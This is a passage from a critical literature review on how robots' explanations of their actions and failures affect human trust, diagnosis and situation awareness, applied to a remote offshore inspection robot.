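Pynadath, Gurney and Wang (2022), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Human-Robot Teams*, used the scouting task with a robot that learned, unlike the faulty robot in 2016. The new robot used model-free reinforcement learning, adjusting its recommendations according to the time lost and the deaths that followed, without a built-in model of how its sensors worked. Its software represented the current policy as a decision tree and read the reason for each recommendation from the tree. If an update changed the tree, the software used the change to explain what the robot had learned.

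Mechanical Turk participants searched 45 buildings with one of three versions of the robot. The first version gave only its decision. The second added the reason, such as traces of dangerous chemicals. The third also explained what it had learned, for instance that it had been wrong about the last building and had updated its model. All three versions were equally capable, and every participant saw the same five mistakes, two deadly and three harmless, in the same order. Gurney and colleagues later analysed data from 148 of the participants.

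Gurney and colleagues report that participants who got both kinds of explanation followed the robot significantly more often than either of the other groups, and made significantly more correct decisions. The increase in compliance seems to have come mainly from advice not to wear protective gear.

Unlike the 2016 results, the finding about correct decisions does not show that people became better at telling good advice from bad. Someone who always followed the robot would have been right in 40 of the 45 buildings (89%), while the average participant was right in only about 29 (65%). Most people followed the robot far too little, so anything that persuaded them to follow it more, such as a friendlier voice, would have improved their decisions.

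Wrong advice to go without gear is also more dangerous to follow than wrong advice to wear it. The most useful figure would be the number of people in each group who followed the two deadly recommendations. If the group with full explanations followed them more often, its higher overall score would hide the same problem as in the invented example.

Compliance rose when the robot gave both the reason for each decision and what it had learned, but not when it gave the reason alone. This may be because people forgave a mistake more readily when the robot acknowledged it and described a correction. Such forgiveness could be justified, since a robot that has corrected an error is more reliable than before. But in one example message, the robot said it would give the same recommendation if it got the same readings again. Participants who read this carefully would have had reason to expect the mistake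 to recur.

Explaining errors can produce too much trust. Wang and colleagues discuss an earlier experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues, in which people who learned beforehand why an automated aid might make mistakes trusted it more, even though it was unreliable. Wang and colleagues compare these explanations to excuses, because they accounted for errors in general without helping anyone recognise one. On an offshore platform, "the camera sometimes gives poor readings in glare" would be an excuse of this kind. An operator could act on a more specific explanation, such as "the camera is facing the sun now, so check this reading".

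Explanations do not always protect trust after failures. In the collapsed-building study, trust in the robot fell sharply once it began having more problems, whether or not participants could ask why.

Habibian and colleagues conclude from their review that robots that communicate what they have learned can gain more trust from the people teaching them. A teacher who has just guided a robot's arm can see from its next attempt whether the lesson worked, but an operator ashore does not have that check. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018) argue in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* that appropriate trust is particularly hard to establish in a learned black-box policy, since people have to know whether the robot has worked out the correct actions. They can eventually learn this by watching the robot, but it may take a long time. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues propose concentrating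 on critical states, where the choice of action matters most. An operator would learn more about when to trust the legged robot from ten clips of its behaviour near unguarded edges than from a month of uneventful gauge readings.

### What trust ratings measure

People's ratings of a robot may depend on how well they did themselves, even when they worked with the same robot. In *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words*, Gurney and colleagues reanalysed the scouting experiments. The robot's mistakes followed a script, so two people with the same version could have different outcomes only if they chose differently when to follow it. Those who chose better later rated the robot more highly, even after the researchers controlled for explanation type and how often people complied.

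In the 2016 data, going from no correct decisions to all correct was associated with ratings about 3.0 points higher for the robot's benevolence and 1.9 points higher for its integrity, on seven-point scales. Correct decisions were not significantly linked to ratings of ability, but only 78 people had answered all the items. Gurney and colleagues suggest that people credit the robot's character for the results of their own choices. The data are correlational, so it is also possible that attentive people both made better decisions and liked the robot more.

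This bias matters because explanations improved decisions in the 2016 study, and better results alone could have raised trust. The effect looks too small to explain the whole increase in trust, however. When participants saw the faulty robot's confidence levels, correct decisions rose by 20 percentage points. Even if ability ratings were as sensitive to outcomes as benevolence ratings, that improvement would raise them by only about 0.6 points, whereas trust in the robot's ability rose by 1.8 points.

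Some questionnaires measure people's trust before they have met the robot. *Comparing Psychometric and Behavioral Predictors of Compliance During Human-AI Interactions* (Gurney, Pynadath and Wang, 2023) used three scouting experiments to compare one of these, the Disposition to Trust Inventory, with participants' responses to the robot's first recommendation. The comparison tested which better predicted how often participants followed its later recommendations.

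In all three experiments, participants' response to the first recommendation predicted their later compliance better than the inventory did. People who followed the first recommendation went on to follow about 9, 4 and 12 percentage points more of the remaining ones than people who ignored it. The inventory did not predict compliance in the first two experiments. In the third, which used the learning robot, people with a more trusting disposition followed its advice less. Behaviour just after the robot's first mistake was an even better predictor than the first response. Participants who followed the next recommendation complied about 19 percentage points more from then on.

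The comparison is a little unfair to questionnaires in general, because the inventory was designed for online shopping and its items are about people, such as whether most folks keep their promises. Ratings of a particular robot are more closely related to behavior. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, trust in the robot's ability had a correlation of 0.43 with how often participants followed its advice. About four-fifths of the variation in compliance was still unexplained, so a site that surveyed its operators' trust would learn only a limited amount about what they do.

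Companies could get better information from their own logs. An operator's behaviour in the first week with a new robot, especially in the hours after its first mistake, should give some indication of how much that operator will rely on it later. But an operator who steadily accepts the robot's calls could be using good judgement or acting out of habit, and the logs alone wouldn't show which. Someone would have to review the accepted calls, find out which were wrong, and check whether the operator had hesitated more over those.

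## Which content helps

When a robot stops, an explanation can state which action failed, what the robot did beforehand, the circumstances that caused the failure, or all of these. Each addition gives the operator more to read and may either supply a fact they lack or repeat information already on the screen.

### Explaining a failed mission

Robb, Liu and Hastie (2023), in *Explanation Styles for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems*, compared five types of explanation for a remote inspection robot that fails to finish its mission. They wrote the explanations by hand, drawing on advice from their industrial partner, the energy company TotalEnergies, and analysed responses from 238 lay people recruited online. Each participant received one type throughout. The table paraphrases the messages for a mission that failed because of a low battery:

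| Type | What the message contains | Low-battery message |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The robot's goal | I meant to go from A to B. |
| Action | Current action | I could not follow my planned path. |
| Action and circumstances | Current action, circumstances | I could not reach my destination because earlier work had left me short of power. |
| Action and history | Current action, past actions | I set off for my destination, slowed to a stop and could not go on. |
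| All three | Current action, past actions, circumstances | I set off for my destination, then slowed to a stop because earlier work had left me short of power, so I could not go on. |

Participants watched seven videos of a simulated robot moving around a gas station. Two showed successful missions, to familiarise people with the robot, and five showed failures. After each video, participants picked what had happened from a list and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They then read the robot's explanation and answered again, so the researchers could measure how much the explanation changed each answer.

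People identified the fault significantly better with the two types of explanation that gave the circumstances than with the three that did not. This is partly because those explanations contained the answer, since someone who has just read that the robot was short of power should be able to pick "low battery" from a list. The study did not test whether participants could use the information, for instance to judge whether the robot could manage a shorter route. Still, the explanations without circumstances did not help people identify the fault, and the two that described only actions made their answers slightly, but not significantly, worse on average.

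Adding history without circumstances was more worrying, because it made people significantly more confident in their diagnosis than the control message did, but no more accurate. The history mostly repeated what the video had shown, and participants may have taken this match as confirmation of whatever they already believed. Similarly, an operator who suspects that the legged robot has jammed a leg could take the message "I left gauge seven, turned aside and stopped" as confirmation simply because it is consistent with a jammed leg.

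Trust was highest among people whose explanations included action, circumstances and history. Robb and colleagues conclude that history increases trust and confidence and helps people keep an accurate mental model, but only when the explanation also gives the circumstances. Their evidence is much stronger for circumstances than for history. The full explanation produced significantly more trust than the control and action-only messages, but the researchers report no significant advantage over action and circumstances in either trust or accuracy. The effect of history is also hard to isolate in the low-battery messages, because the version with circumstances already mentions the robot's earlier work.

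### Trusting a robot that keeps failing

Every group watched the same robot fail the same five missions, so its chance of completing the next mission was the same for all of them. If people who read the full explanations expected it to succeed more often, their extra trust was unwarranted. However, a robot that correctly reports a low battery is easier to help than one that only restates its goal. Participants would have been right to trust the robot's fault reports more, since every diagnosis in the experiment was correct. The questionnaire gave a single score for trust, so it doesn't distinguish trust in the robot's ability to complete missions from trust in its fault reports.

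The wording of the original low-battery message is suspect because it makes bad planning sound like the result of diligence. The robot attributes its lack of power to having been "working hard previously", but a robot that sets off without enough charge to arrive has planned badly. The phrase resembles the excuses that raised people's trust in an unreliable aid in Dzindolet's experiment. A message such as "I set off with 20% battery, but this route needs 30%" would tell the operator what to check before the next mission. It might also lower their trust in the robot's planning, which would be appropriate.

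Robb and colleagues also write that explanations help rebuild trust after an error. But they measured trust only once, after the last video, so they could not observe whether it fell after a failure and recovered after an explanation. People who had read fuller explanations did end with higher trust scores than people who had read almost nothing.

### Circumstances, history and remedies

The five types come from an earlier study of a robot that shares a room with its user. Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021), in *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, simulated a robot that had to carry objects such as a milk carton from a dining table to a kitchen counter. They wanted explanations that would help ordinary people get a stuck robot going again, so they asked participants to choose a remedy as well as a cause.

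One study recruited 80 people online and excluded ten who diagnosed every failure correctly before receiving any explanations, on the assumption that they were not novices. The remaining 70 diagnosed six failures without help and then twelve more, either with one of four types of explanation or with none. Explanations that included the circumstances of a failure improved diagnosis more than explanations of actions alone (p = .014) and more than no explanation (p = .001). They also led to better choices of remedy than no explanation did (p = .007). Someone told only that "the robot could not find the object" might look for a software fault, whereas adding "because something is hiding it" makes the remedy obvious.

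Das and colleagues recommend including history too. In their study, people who received history improved more than people who received no explanation, but the researchers report no significant advantage over explanations without history. The later study has the same gap, so neither establishes that history adds anything once people know the circumstances.

History may be more useful in tasks with several steps. The kitchen robot had to find an object, grasp it, lift it and put it down, so people who learned that it had finished scanning the table could rule out several possible problems. The inspection robot in the videos only had to travel from one point to another. On the offshore platform, "I photographed gauge eight but could not read the dial" would tell the operator that the robot had reached the gauge and that its camera was working, while "I left gauge seven and then stopped" would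 add nothing to the position already shown on the map.

Das and colleagues also separated failures with a visible cause, such as an object out of reach, from internal failures, such as software errors. Full explanations improved diagnosis of both kinds compared with no explanation. The researchers considered them especially valuable for internal failures, which people cannot diagnose by looking at the scene. More failures are like this for a remote operator, including the stop caused by wet grating.

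A household study provides limited evidence about inspection. Experienced operators may be more like the ten people the researchers removed than the 70 they kept. Each group in the analysis had only 13 to 15 people, and the study did not measure trust. A second experiment with 41 people found no significant difference in benefit between hand-written explanations and ones generated by a neural network, but with groups this small it could easily have missed a difference.

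### Several reasons, briefly stated

Explanations of a robot's normal behaviour raise a different problem, because the software may not be sure of the reason. Chiyah Garcia and colleagues used their chat interface, MIRIAM, to investigate how many possible reasons to give and how much detail each one needs. Using terms from research on song recommendations, they call an explanation more complete if it gives more of the possible reasons, and more sound if each reason includes more detail from an expert's model of the vehicle. A reason can be highly sound in this sense and still be false, if the expert was wrong.

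For the spiralling vehicle, the brief reason was that it was getting a GPS fix, while the detailed one added that this was at the start of a survey and would improve the quality of the data. The 21 participants all worked with software for underwater vehicles, as operators or engineers for example. Each watched recordings of three missions with one type of explanation, seven people to a type, and rated their own understanding after each mission:

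| | Several detailed reasons | One detailed reason | Several brief reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soundness | High | High | Low |
| Completeness | High | Low | High |
| Understanding of how the vehicle works (1–7) | 5.05 | 4.81 | 5.57 |
| Understanding of what it was doing (1–7) | 5.57 | 5.19 | 6.14 |
| Worth reading (1–7) | 5.76 | 5.62 | 6.24 |
| Trust (%) | 76.7 | 68.4 | 72.0 |

Several brief reasons produced significantly higher ratings of understanding than either alternative. Ratings of trust and of whether the explanations were worth reading did not differ significantly. Trust was highest with several detailed reasons rather than several brief ones, but groups of seven are too small to make much of this.

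These are self-ratings, not test scores, and a short list of familiar phrases may have made people feel well informed. The statistics also make the result look more certain than it is. The published test statistic for overall understanding is 17.8, which is about the largest that 21 untied scores could produce, even with no overlap between the three groups. The averages and spreads show that the groups did overlap, so the researchers presumably counted each person's ratings of three missions as separate evidence. Ratings from the same person tend to be similar, so counting them separately makes a small sample look larger.

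The second mission suggests why giving only one reason might be a poor choice. MIRIAM's most likely reason changed as more data arrived, so participants who had received only one reason read a different one when the operator in the video asked again. Their ratings suffered more than those of participants who had received all the possible reasons from the start. Chiyah Garcia and colleagues suggest that the system seemed to change its mind, which might also explain the lower average trust. But by the third mission, the group given one detailed reason had the highest ratings for understanding how the vehicle worked. One reason at a time may be enough on a long mission if nothing is urgent.

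The researchers did not test explanations that give a single brief reason, because they thought these would leave out too much to be useful in their domain. This is unfortunate, since many interfaces would use such a message, for example "Stopped: wet grating", and the experiment does not show whether it would be good enough.

### Specialists and members of the public

The results of the two studies from the same research group seem to conflict on length. Members of the public did best with explanations that gave the circumstances, and trusted the longest ones most, while specialists preferred short ones. Robb and colleagues anticipated that expert operators might find the full explanations in their study too verbose.

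Some of the disagreement can be explained by differences in what the extra words said. The useful addition for the public was that the robot had run short of power, which they could not tell from the video. The extra detail for the specialists was that a GPS fix improves the quality of survey data, which they presumably knew already. Both results fit the rule that an explanation should include the fact that distinguishes between possible causes and leave out what the reader already knows. The operator ashore can tell from "stopped because the grating is wet and there is no dry way round" that the stop is a precaution rather than a fault. An estimate of grip to two decimal places would probably not help unless the operator suspected that the robot was being too cautious.

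The situations also differed. The public watched a robot fail, where the main question is what went wrong, while the specialists watched vehicles doing routine work, such as spiralling up for a GPS fix. An expert who needs only a few words about a routine manoeuvre may want much more after an unexplained stop. How many reasons to give also depends on the situation. MIRIAM offered several because the cause was uncertain, whereas the fault in the videos was always known. A robot that has measured a flat battery need not also list a jammed leg as a possible cause.

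These comparisons are speculative because the studies differ in several ways, including how they measured understanding. An experiment that gave both groups the same failures and routine manoeuvres could separate the effects of expertise from those of the situation. It would also need to test participants' diagnoses instead of relying on their ratings.

Messages sent during a mission may need different content again. In *Enhancing Situation Awareness through Model-Based Explanation Generation*, Gavriilidis, Konstas and colleagues (2024) compared explanation styles for real-time updates from remote robots and fine-tuned language models to write them. They argue that operators need to understand the robot's state and its environment to help it effectively. An update that the robot has stopped would therefore be incomplete if it left out the wet grating that caused the stop, even if the operator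 had not asked why.

### Giving people the styles they prefer

If people need different things from an explanation, a robot could adapt its style to the person or the job. In a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *The Influence of Adapting an Agent's Explanation Style*, Kap (2022) tested this in a simulated rescue. Participants led a team with a robot that explored a disaster site, gave advice and sometimes asked for it.

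Kap first tried to find out which explanation styles suited a team leader. The five styles included naming the most important factor in a decision, stating the robot's confidence, and explaining why it chose one action over another. Kap emailed the teams of a British volunteer rescue organisation, but nobody had replied after three weeks, so 21 non-experts ranked the styles instead. When they imagined themselves as the leader, they ranked naming the most important factor first in every situation. Always using that style would have left nothing to adapt, so Kap alternated between the two highest-ranked styles for each situation. When the robot gave advice, for example, it either named the main factor or stated its confidence.

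In the main experiment, 46 students and recent graduates received either these preferred styles or styles chosen at random:

| | Random styles | Preferred styles | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (1–7) | 4.84 | 5.32 | .016 |
| Satisfaction with explanations (1–7) | 5.07 | 5.87 | .046 |
| How understandable the robot seemed (1–7) | 5.33 | 5.99 | .006 |
| Situation awareness (0–100) | 82.1 | 83.9 | .46 |
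| Survivors saved | 34.4% | 36.2% | .43 |

The preferred styles improved how people felt about the robot but had no clear effect on what they knew or achieved. The 95% confidence interval for the effect on awareness, calculated from the published figures, runs from about 3 points worse to 7 points better. The awareness test was also too easy to reveal much, and a stricter one might have found a difference. Kap paused the simulation after two and a half minutes and asked about details such as the robot's position, but scored the answers generously. A participant who placed the robot at (15, 15) when it was at (30, 30) would still get six points out of ten, and everyone scored above 60 overall.

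People who received the preferred styles trusted the robot more but accepted its advice less often, 4.7 times on average compared with 6.2 (p = .038). Kap suggests that they understood the advice better and so were more willing to reject it. However, Kap did not record how much advice each person received, so this group may have had less advice to accept. They saved about as many survivors as the others, so there is no sign that they were better or worse at deciding when to reject advice.

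The experiment is weak evidence that adapting explanations helps, because one group received explanations that people had already said they liked and the other received a random mixture. A robot that used the most popular style for everything might have done just as well. Consistency could also explain part of the increase in trust, as Kap acknowledges.

The participants' comments are more useful for designing an interface. When asked what influenced their choices, they mentioned the robot's confidence most often, and they also often mentioned its estimates of how long an action would take. Several complained that the explanations were too long or too frequent, and two found it hard to follow both the map and the chat. Kap kept the styles similar in length so that no group would get more information than another. That made sense for an experiment, but it isn't a good reason for an inspection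 robot to send long messages.

### Pictures and speech, in small or large amounts

In *What Is My Robot Thinking?*, Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2026) varied both how much information a robot gave and how the robot presented it. The 25 participants used a joystick to steer a robot arm beside them, while software guessed which object they wanted and helped move the arm towards it. In the no-feedback condition, participants had to infer the guess from the arm's movements.

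The researchers tested four kinds of feedback. A sparse display drew a box around the object the robot predicted the user wanted, and a rich one put boxes around all the candidates, with labels and confidence scores. Sparse speech named the new object whenever the prediction changed. Rich speech gave the confidence for every candidate above 40%.

All four kinds significantly increased the share of time the robot's guess matched the user's actual goal, and reduced how often the guess changed. No kind did significantly better than another on either measure. Telling people the robot's current guess seems to have been enough, because they could correct it with the joystick.

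Trust did not follow the same pattern. Participants used the arm to put groceries on shelves and to sort recycling from a more cluttered table. Only the sparse display significantly increased trust compared with no feedback, and only in the sorting task, from 4.56 to 5.52 on a seven-point scale. People's preferences also depended on the task:

| Preferred option | Shelving | Sorting |
|---|---|---|
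| Sparse display | 24% | 48% |
| Rich display | 52% | 16% |
| Sparse speech | 12% | 16% |
| Rich speech | 0% | 8% |
| No feedback or no assistance | 12% | 12% |

When there was little to look at, most people liked the confidence scores. On the cluttered table, one participant did not look at the labels or numbers. Rich speech was unpopular in both tasks, and one person could not concentrate because of it. The messages cannot have been very long, because no more than two objects can be above 40% at once if the confidence scores add up to 100%. Two objects and two percentages were apparently still too much to listen to while steering, particularly when the guess kept changing.

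For inspection, the study is evidence against running spoken commentary while the operator is driving, but much weaker evidence against using sentences in general. The speech reported the robot's guess without giving a reason for it, and the researchers did not test written sentences, which stay on the screen until the operator has time to read them. The participants also steered continuously and could see the arm, whereas someone who watches a robot walk between gauges for an hour has more attention to spare and sees much less of what is happening.

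### Teaching by example instead of in sentences

Some facts about a robot are hard to put into a useful sentence. "The robot avoids wet grating", for example, gives no idea of the longest detour the robot will accept. A few examples can show where the limit lies. Suppose, in an invented case, that the robot treats each metre of walking as a cost of 1 and each wet patch as a cost of *w*, and takes the cheapest route. The operator watches two recordings:

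- The robot walks 6 extra metres to avoid a wet patch, so *w* is at least 6.
- The robot crosses a wet patch when the dry route is 15 metres longer, so *w* is at most 15.

The operator can now predict that the robot will make a 4-metre detour and that it won't make a 20-metre one. They need more examples to predict what it will do for detours between 6 and 15 metres. Each example rules out every value of *w* that would have made the robot choose the other route. The method depends on the robot weighing the same factors in the same way everywhere, which a neural network may not do.

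*Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* tested teaching of this kind with two robots in simple grid worlds. One robot was a taxi that had to deliver a package, avoiding mud if the detour was worth it. The researcher disguised features such as mud, which appeared as yellow squares, so participants had to learn from the robot's behaviour how undesirable each feature was. All 39 participants watched correct demonstrations and then practised on new maps. One group only predicted the robot's path, and a second also explained their predictions. A third was given a wrong path, based on a mistake earlier learners had often made, and had to explain and correct it.

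None of the study's six hypotheses was supported, and the groups did not differ significantly in how well they predicted the robot's path, either immediately or a day or so later. On average, people who had only made predictions got fewer paths right in the second test than in the first, while the other two groups improved. This difference was not significant (p = .590), although the study's abstract presents it as a sign that explaining and correcting mistakes improves retention. Only 30 people returned for the second test, 8 to 12 per group, and the study estimates that a proper test would need at least 20 per group and perhaps 40.

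Every group learned from demonstrations and none from written descriptions of the policy, so the experiment cannot show which works better. Operators might also learn differently than these participants did. They would know that the yellow square was mud, and research in mathematics classrooms suggests that wrong examples help students who already know more about the subject.

Predicting a robot's path on a new map is a more demanding test of an operator's mental model than rating their own understanding, and it would work equally well for explanations in sentences. After an operator has read the legged robot's messages for a month, researchers could show them a plan of the platform with wet patches in new places and ask them to draw the route the robot would take to gauge eight. Comparing the drawing with the robot's route in simulation would show how much the operator had learned from the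 messages.

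## When the robot should explain

The designer of an inspection interface has to decide who starts the exchange, whether the reason comes before, during or after the robot's action, and how often messages arrive. These choices are independent. The robot could volunteer its reason for a detour just before it turns, or give it an hour later when the operator asks. Some experiments change two of them at once, or change the content of the explanation along with its timing, which makes it easy to attribute an effect to the wrong change.

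### Offering reasons or waiting for questions

An explanation is "pushed" if the robot gives it unasked and "pulled" if the operator has to request it. Chiou, Demir and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Human–Robot Teaming*, argue that pulling takes more mental work. The operator has to take at least five steps: work out what information is missing, form a question, send it, watch for the reply and take it in. A pushed message generally requires only the last two.

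A constant stream of unprompted messages from the robot takes effort to follow, because the operator has to monitor it and pick out what matters. Operators may also become passive and fail to notice when they need to ask for more information.

The number of steps gives a rough way to compare the two approaches. Suppose every step takes the same effort, the robot has N explanations it could give, and the operator would have asked for a share q of them:

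effort with pushing = 2 × N

effort with pulling = 5 × q × N

The two are equal when q is 0.4, so pushing messages saves effort only if the operator would have asked for more than 40% of them. In practice, the steps don't all take the same effort, since working out what to ask about a puzzling stop is harder than reading "low battery". But the calculation shows that pushing saves work only if the robot chooses its messages well.

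A robot that explains only on request fails operators who need a reason but never ask for one. In pilot tests, Chiou and colleagues found that most participants did not ask such a robot for information. An operator who wrongly assumes that an inspection robot stopped because a leg jammed has no obvious reason to ask why, so designers should not take an operator's silence as understanding.

Remote operators may need both approaches. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) tested remote supervision in a simulator that used software and maps from a team's entry in an underground robotics competition. It concludes that operators must be able to step in on their own initiative and robots must be able to ask for help. The study examined interventions rather than explanations, but a request for help is more useful if it includes the reason.

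### Four versions of a rescue robot

Chiou and colleagues compared pushing and pulling with 60 people from Arizona State University and the surrounding community. Each participant did two 20-minute missions with a robot searching a damaged building in *Minecraft*, a setting similar to that of the collapsed-building study described earlier. A trained researcher secretly controlled the robot and sent its scripted messages. Participants watched a live video feed and marked victims, blockages and new openings on a paper map that showed the building before the collapse.

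The robot agreed a route with the participant in advance. In each mission it met four blockages and four unexpected openings, which gave it reasons to depart from the plan. The researchers randomly assigned 15 people to each of four conditions:

| Condition | What the robot did |
|---|---|
| Always explain | Volunteered a reason for each departure and answered further questions |
| Explain if asked | Gave reasons only on request |
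| Explain if asked, after practice | Did the same, but participants had begun their training by asking it a question |
| Never explain | Replied to requests for a reason that it was unable to help |

In all four conditions, the robot also sent routine updates, such as which room it would search next. The researchers added the practice condition because few people had asked questions in the pilot.

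The measure of shared situation awareness was the percentage of collapses and openings that participants marked correctly on the map. It did not differ significantly between the conditions overall (F(3,56) = 1.93, p = .136), nor did the share of victims identified (p = .728), workload (p = .424) or trust in the robot.

In pairwise comparisons, awareness was better with a robot that always explained than with one that explained on request after practice (p = .020). This evidence is weak because the researchers did not correct for making six comparisons among the four conditions. A strict correction would require a p-value below about .008. Their uncorrected method is also normally used only when the overall result is significant. Awareness did not differ reliably between always explaining and never explaining, which is the most important comparison for judging whether explanations help at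 all.

Explaining without being asked had a clearer effect on how many questions participants asked. Those whose robot always explained asked fewer "why" questions than those whose robot explained only on request (p = .032), and fewer questions of other kinds than any other group. This fits the idea that unprompted explanations save operators the work of asking, although participants did not report a lower workload.

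Practice in asking led operators to ask more questions, but the extra questions were mostly about things like the robot's status and location, and they did not lead to better maps. The robot also volunteered about as many messages to this group as to the group that always got explanations, which the researchers had not intended. The number of volunteered messages therefore cannot explain the difference in awareness between the two groups.

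The experiment could plausibly have missed a benefit. Participants could often see a blockage on the video, so the robot's explanation added little. The group that always got explanations had the least experience of *Minecraft*, with an average self-rating of 3.27, compared with 5.73 for the group that got them only on request. Workload averaged 24.5 out of a possible 30 across the experiment, which left little room for one condition to raise it.

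The robot also made no mistakes, so participants never had to use an explanation to decide whether to reject its judgement. The result therefore provides little evidence about a robot that sometimes misjudges wet grating, particularly if the operator's camera shows only a handrail.

### How much is a moderate amount?

Despite these results, Chiou and colleagues recommend that robots push relevant information and give a moderate level of explanation. Their support comes largely from regressions that relate the number of messages of each kind to the scores across all four conditions. The regressions account for 20.7% of the variation in victims identified and 14.6% in awareness.

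In the awareness model, explanations contribute:

change in map accuracy = 8.65 × n − 3.80 × n²

If n is the number of explanations per mission, one explanation is associated with an improvement of about 4.9 percentage points, two with an improvement of 2.1 points, and three with a decline of 8.3 points. The best number is only slightly above one, so "moderate" would mean about one explanation in a 20-minute mission.

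The researchers counted only answers to "why" questions as explanations. They classed reasons the robot volunteered as pushed information, along with routine updates, so the curve cannot show how many reasons a robot should volunteer.

The regressions are also much weaker evidence than the comparison between conditions. The researchers assigned conditions at random, but participants chose how many questions to ask. Losing track of the robot could lead someone both to ask more questions and to draw a poor map, even if the answers did no harm. The researchers used a stepwise method, which chooses predictors by how well they fit the data and then tests them on the same data, making the p-values too small. The published statistics imply 120 observations from 60 people, so the models treated each person's two missions as independent.

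The results also conflict on whether the robot should push a moderate number of messages. In the awareness model, awareness rises and then falls as the number of pushed messages increases, which fits the advice. In the model for victims identified, the coefficients are −0.07 for the number of messages and +0.01 for its square, so the curve falls and then rises. This contradicts the researchers' conclusion that moderate pushing went with better performance. The experiment gives designers some reason to limit how many messages the robot pushes, but it doesn't establish a target number.

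### Before, during or after the action

A robot that predicts a problem can give its reason before it fails. LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues (2024), in *Reactive or Proactive?*, tested this with 186 people who watched videos online. A robot with a wheeled base and one arm had to put a screw into a tray, called a caddy, in a workspace it shared with a person. One version of its software waited for an action to fail before explaining. Another continuously checked its assumptions, such as whether the screw bin was still in place, and explained before attempting a step that was likely to fail. Each participant saw three failures, one with each kind of message:

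| | Failure only | Explanation after failure | Explanation before failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason given | None | The action that failed | The underlying cause |
| Trust (1–7) | 3.66 | 4.08 | 4.47 |
| Explained at an appropriate time (1–7) | 3.76 | 4.35 | 5.52 |
| Correct cause chosen: bin empty | 24% | 38% | 63% |
| Correct cause chosen: bin moved | 59% | 57% | 73% |
| Correct cause chosen: caddy too far away | 33% | 39% | 81% |

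LeMasurier and colleagues recommend proactive explanations, but their experiment cannot separate the effect of timing from that of content. Only the early message gave the underlying cause. The later one might report that the robot could not pick up a screw because it could not detect one, which left open whether the bin was empty or the camera had failed. The extra information probably accounts for much of the improvement in diagnosis.

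Content seems to have influenced even the ratings of timing. The two late messages came at the same point, yet people rated the timing of the one that gave a reason 0.59 points higher (p = .0048). That is half the 1.17-point gap between the late explanation and the early one. Timing probably mattered as well, because participants were less inclined to say that the proactive robot should have explained sooner, and the two late versions did not differ here. An experiment that gave the same cause before and after the failure would show how much timing matters.

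The predictions in the videos were also correct, whereas a real robot would give some false alarms. Suppose the legged robot approaches 200 wet stretches of grating in a month and could not safely cross 10 of them. It warns about 8 of those 10, but also about 19 (10%) of the 190 it could have crossed safely. That makes 19 of its 27 warnings (70%) false alarms, and operators might soon stop reading the warnings.

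Waiting to explain can be worthwhile if the robot uses the time to look for a solution. One participant in the video study accepted a delay for this reason. Similarly, the inspection robot might look for a dry route before it reports that it cannot reach gauge eight.

Sometimes the robot has to explain while the operator is waiting for it. In *When Robots Say No*, Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025) had 38 people play a firefighting game with a robot teammate that was sometimes out of view. Halfway through, the robot declined a call for help for 30 seconds. It told half of the participants only "I'm busy" and told the others that it first had to help someone leave the building.

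Average trust on a ten-point scale fell immediately whether or not people received the reason, from 8.1 to 4.3 without it and from 8.0 to 4.7 with it. By the end of the game, trust had recovered to 7.9 among people who had received the reason but to only 6.2 among the others (p = .026). A study that measured trust only just after the message would have missed this difference.

Results were less favourable on the longer questionnaire that participants filled in before and after the game. Average scores fell by 6.4 points without the reason and 5.8 points with it. Webb and colleagues emphasise that only the first fall was statistically significant, but the two are almost the same size. Both messages came during the refusal, so the study is evidence for giving a reason but doesn't show whether that is a better time to give it than earlier or later.

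Explanations given after a mission come too late to affect the operator's decisions during it, but they can still improve the operator's mental model for the next mission, as the National Academies committee expected.

### How often to explain

People seem to want reasons mainly when something unusual happens. In *When Do People Want an Explanation from a Robot?* (2024), 186 participants watched 16 videos of situations ranging from successful interactions to errors and things the robot could not do. A reason was among the two highest-rated responses in every situation except when the robot was behaving normally and successfully. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025) found that the more surprised people were by scenes of a robot cleaning a kitchen, the more they wanted an explanation.

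Gestures do not appear to remove people's desire for an explanation. In *Reasons People Want Explanations After Unrecoverable Pre-Handover Failures* (2020), 372 people watched a robot fail to hand over a cup that was slightly out of reach. They wanted an explanation whether or not the robot shook its head or moved its arm. *The Need for Verbal Robot Explanations* used a similar scene with 366 people to examine what makes a good explanation, including its timing.

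All four studies concerned robots working beside people, and three relied on videos. The studies recorded what people wanted, which may differ from what would help them. Newer research on timing also includes people near the robot. *When to Explain* (Love, Bermejo and colleagues, 2026), for example, is a field study of failure explanations for older adults.

Surprise is a less dependable guide to when a robot should explain itself if the operator is remote, because the operator may not see the surprising event. The robot could instead compare its actions with the last plan it sent ashore and explain any difference that affects the mission. The rescue robot in Chiou and colleagues' experiment similarly explained departures from its plan. The researchers had assumed, without a prior study, that these were the events people would want explained.

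Routine explanations can easily become too frequent. In *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots*, Young, Lian and colleagues (2026) tested spoken messages from a four-legged robot guide dog. The 12 participants, two of them blind or visually impaired and the other ten wearing eye masks, held its harness as it led them along a hallway. A language model wrote messages of up to eight words about nearby obstacles and, in two of the three versions, the planned route.

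Participants generally gave the highest trust and satisfaction ratings to the version that described obstacles and the route every three seconds. They rated it above a version that gave the same kinds of information every two seconds. If each message had eight words, the first version would run at 160 words a minute and the second at 240, which is faster than most people talk. The second version also drew on more camera frames, so the rate may not be the only reason for its lower ratings.

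Someone walking blindfolded needs guidance much more often than an operator supervising a gauge round, so neither rate is a sensible target for inspection. The study only adds to the evidence that more messages are not always better. Some MIRIAM users also found some updates too frequent. A site would do better to set its own limit by counting how many pushed messages operators act on and how many they ignore.

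### Explaining over a slow link

None of these experiments tested explanations over a delayed, low-bandwidth link, but arithmetic shows how such a link would change the choice. Suppose the legged robot's connection carries 1,000 bits per second and delays every message by 20 seconds in each direction. At eight bits per character, a 100-character message takes 0.8 seconds to send, so it reaches the operator about 21 seconds after the robot starts sending it. If the operator has to ask first, the answer arrives at least 41 seconds after they send the question. A 50-kilobyte photograph takes 400 seconds to send, plus the 20-second delay.

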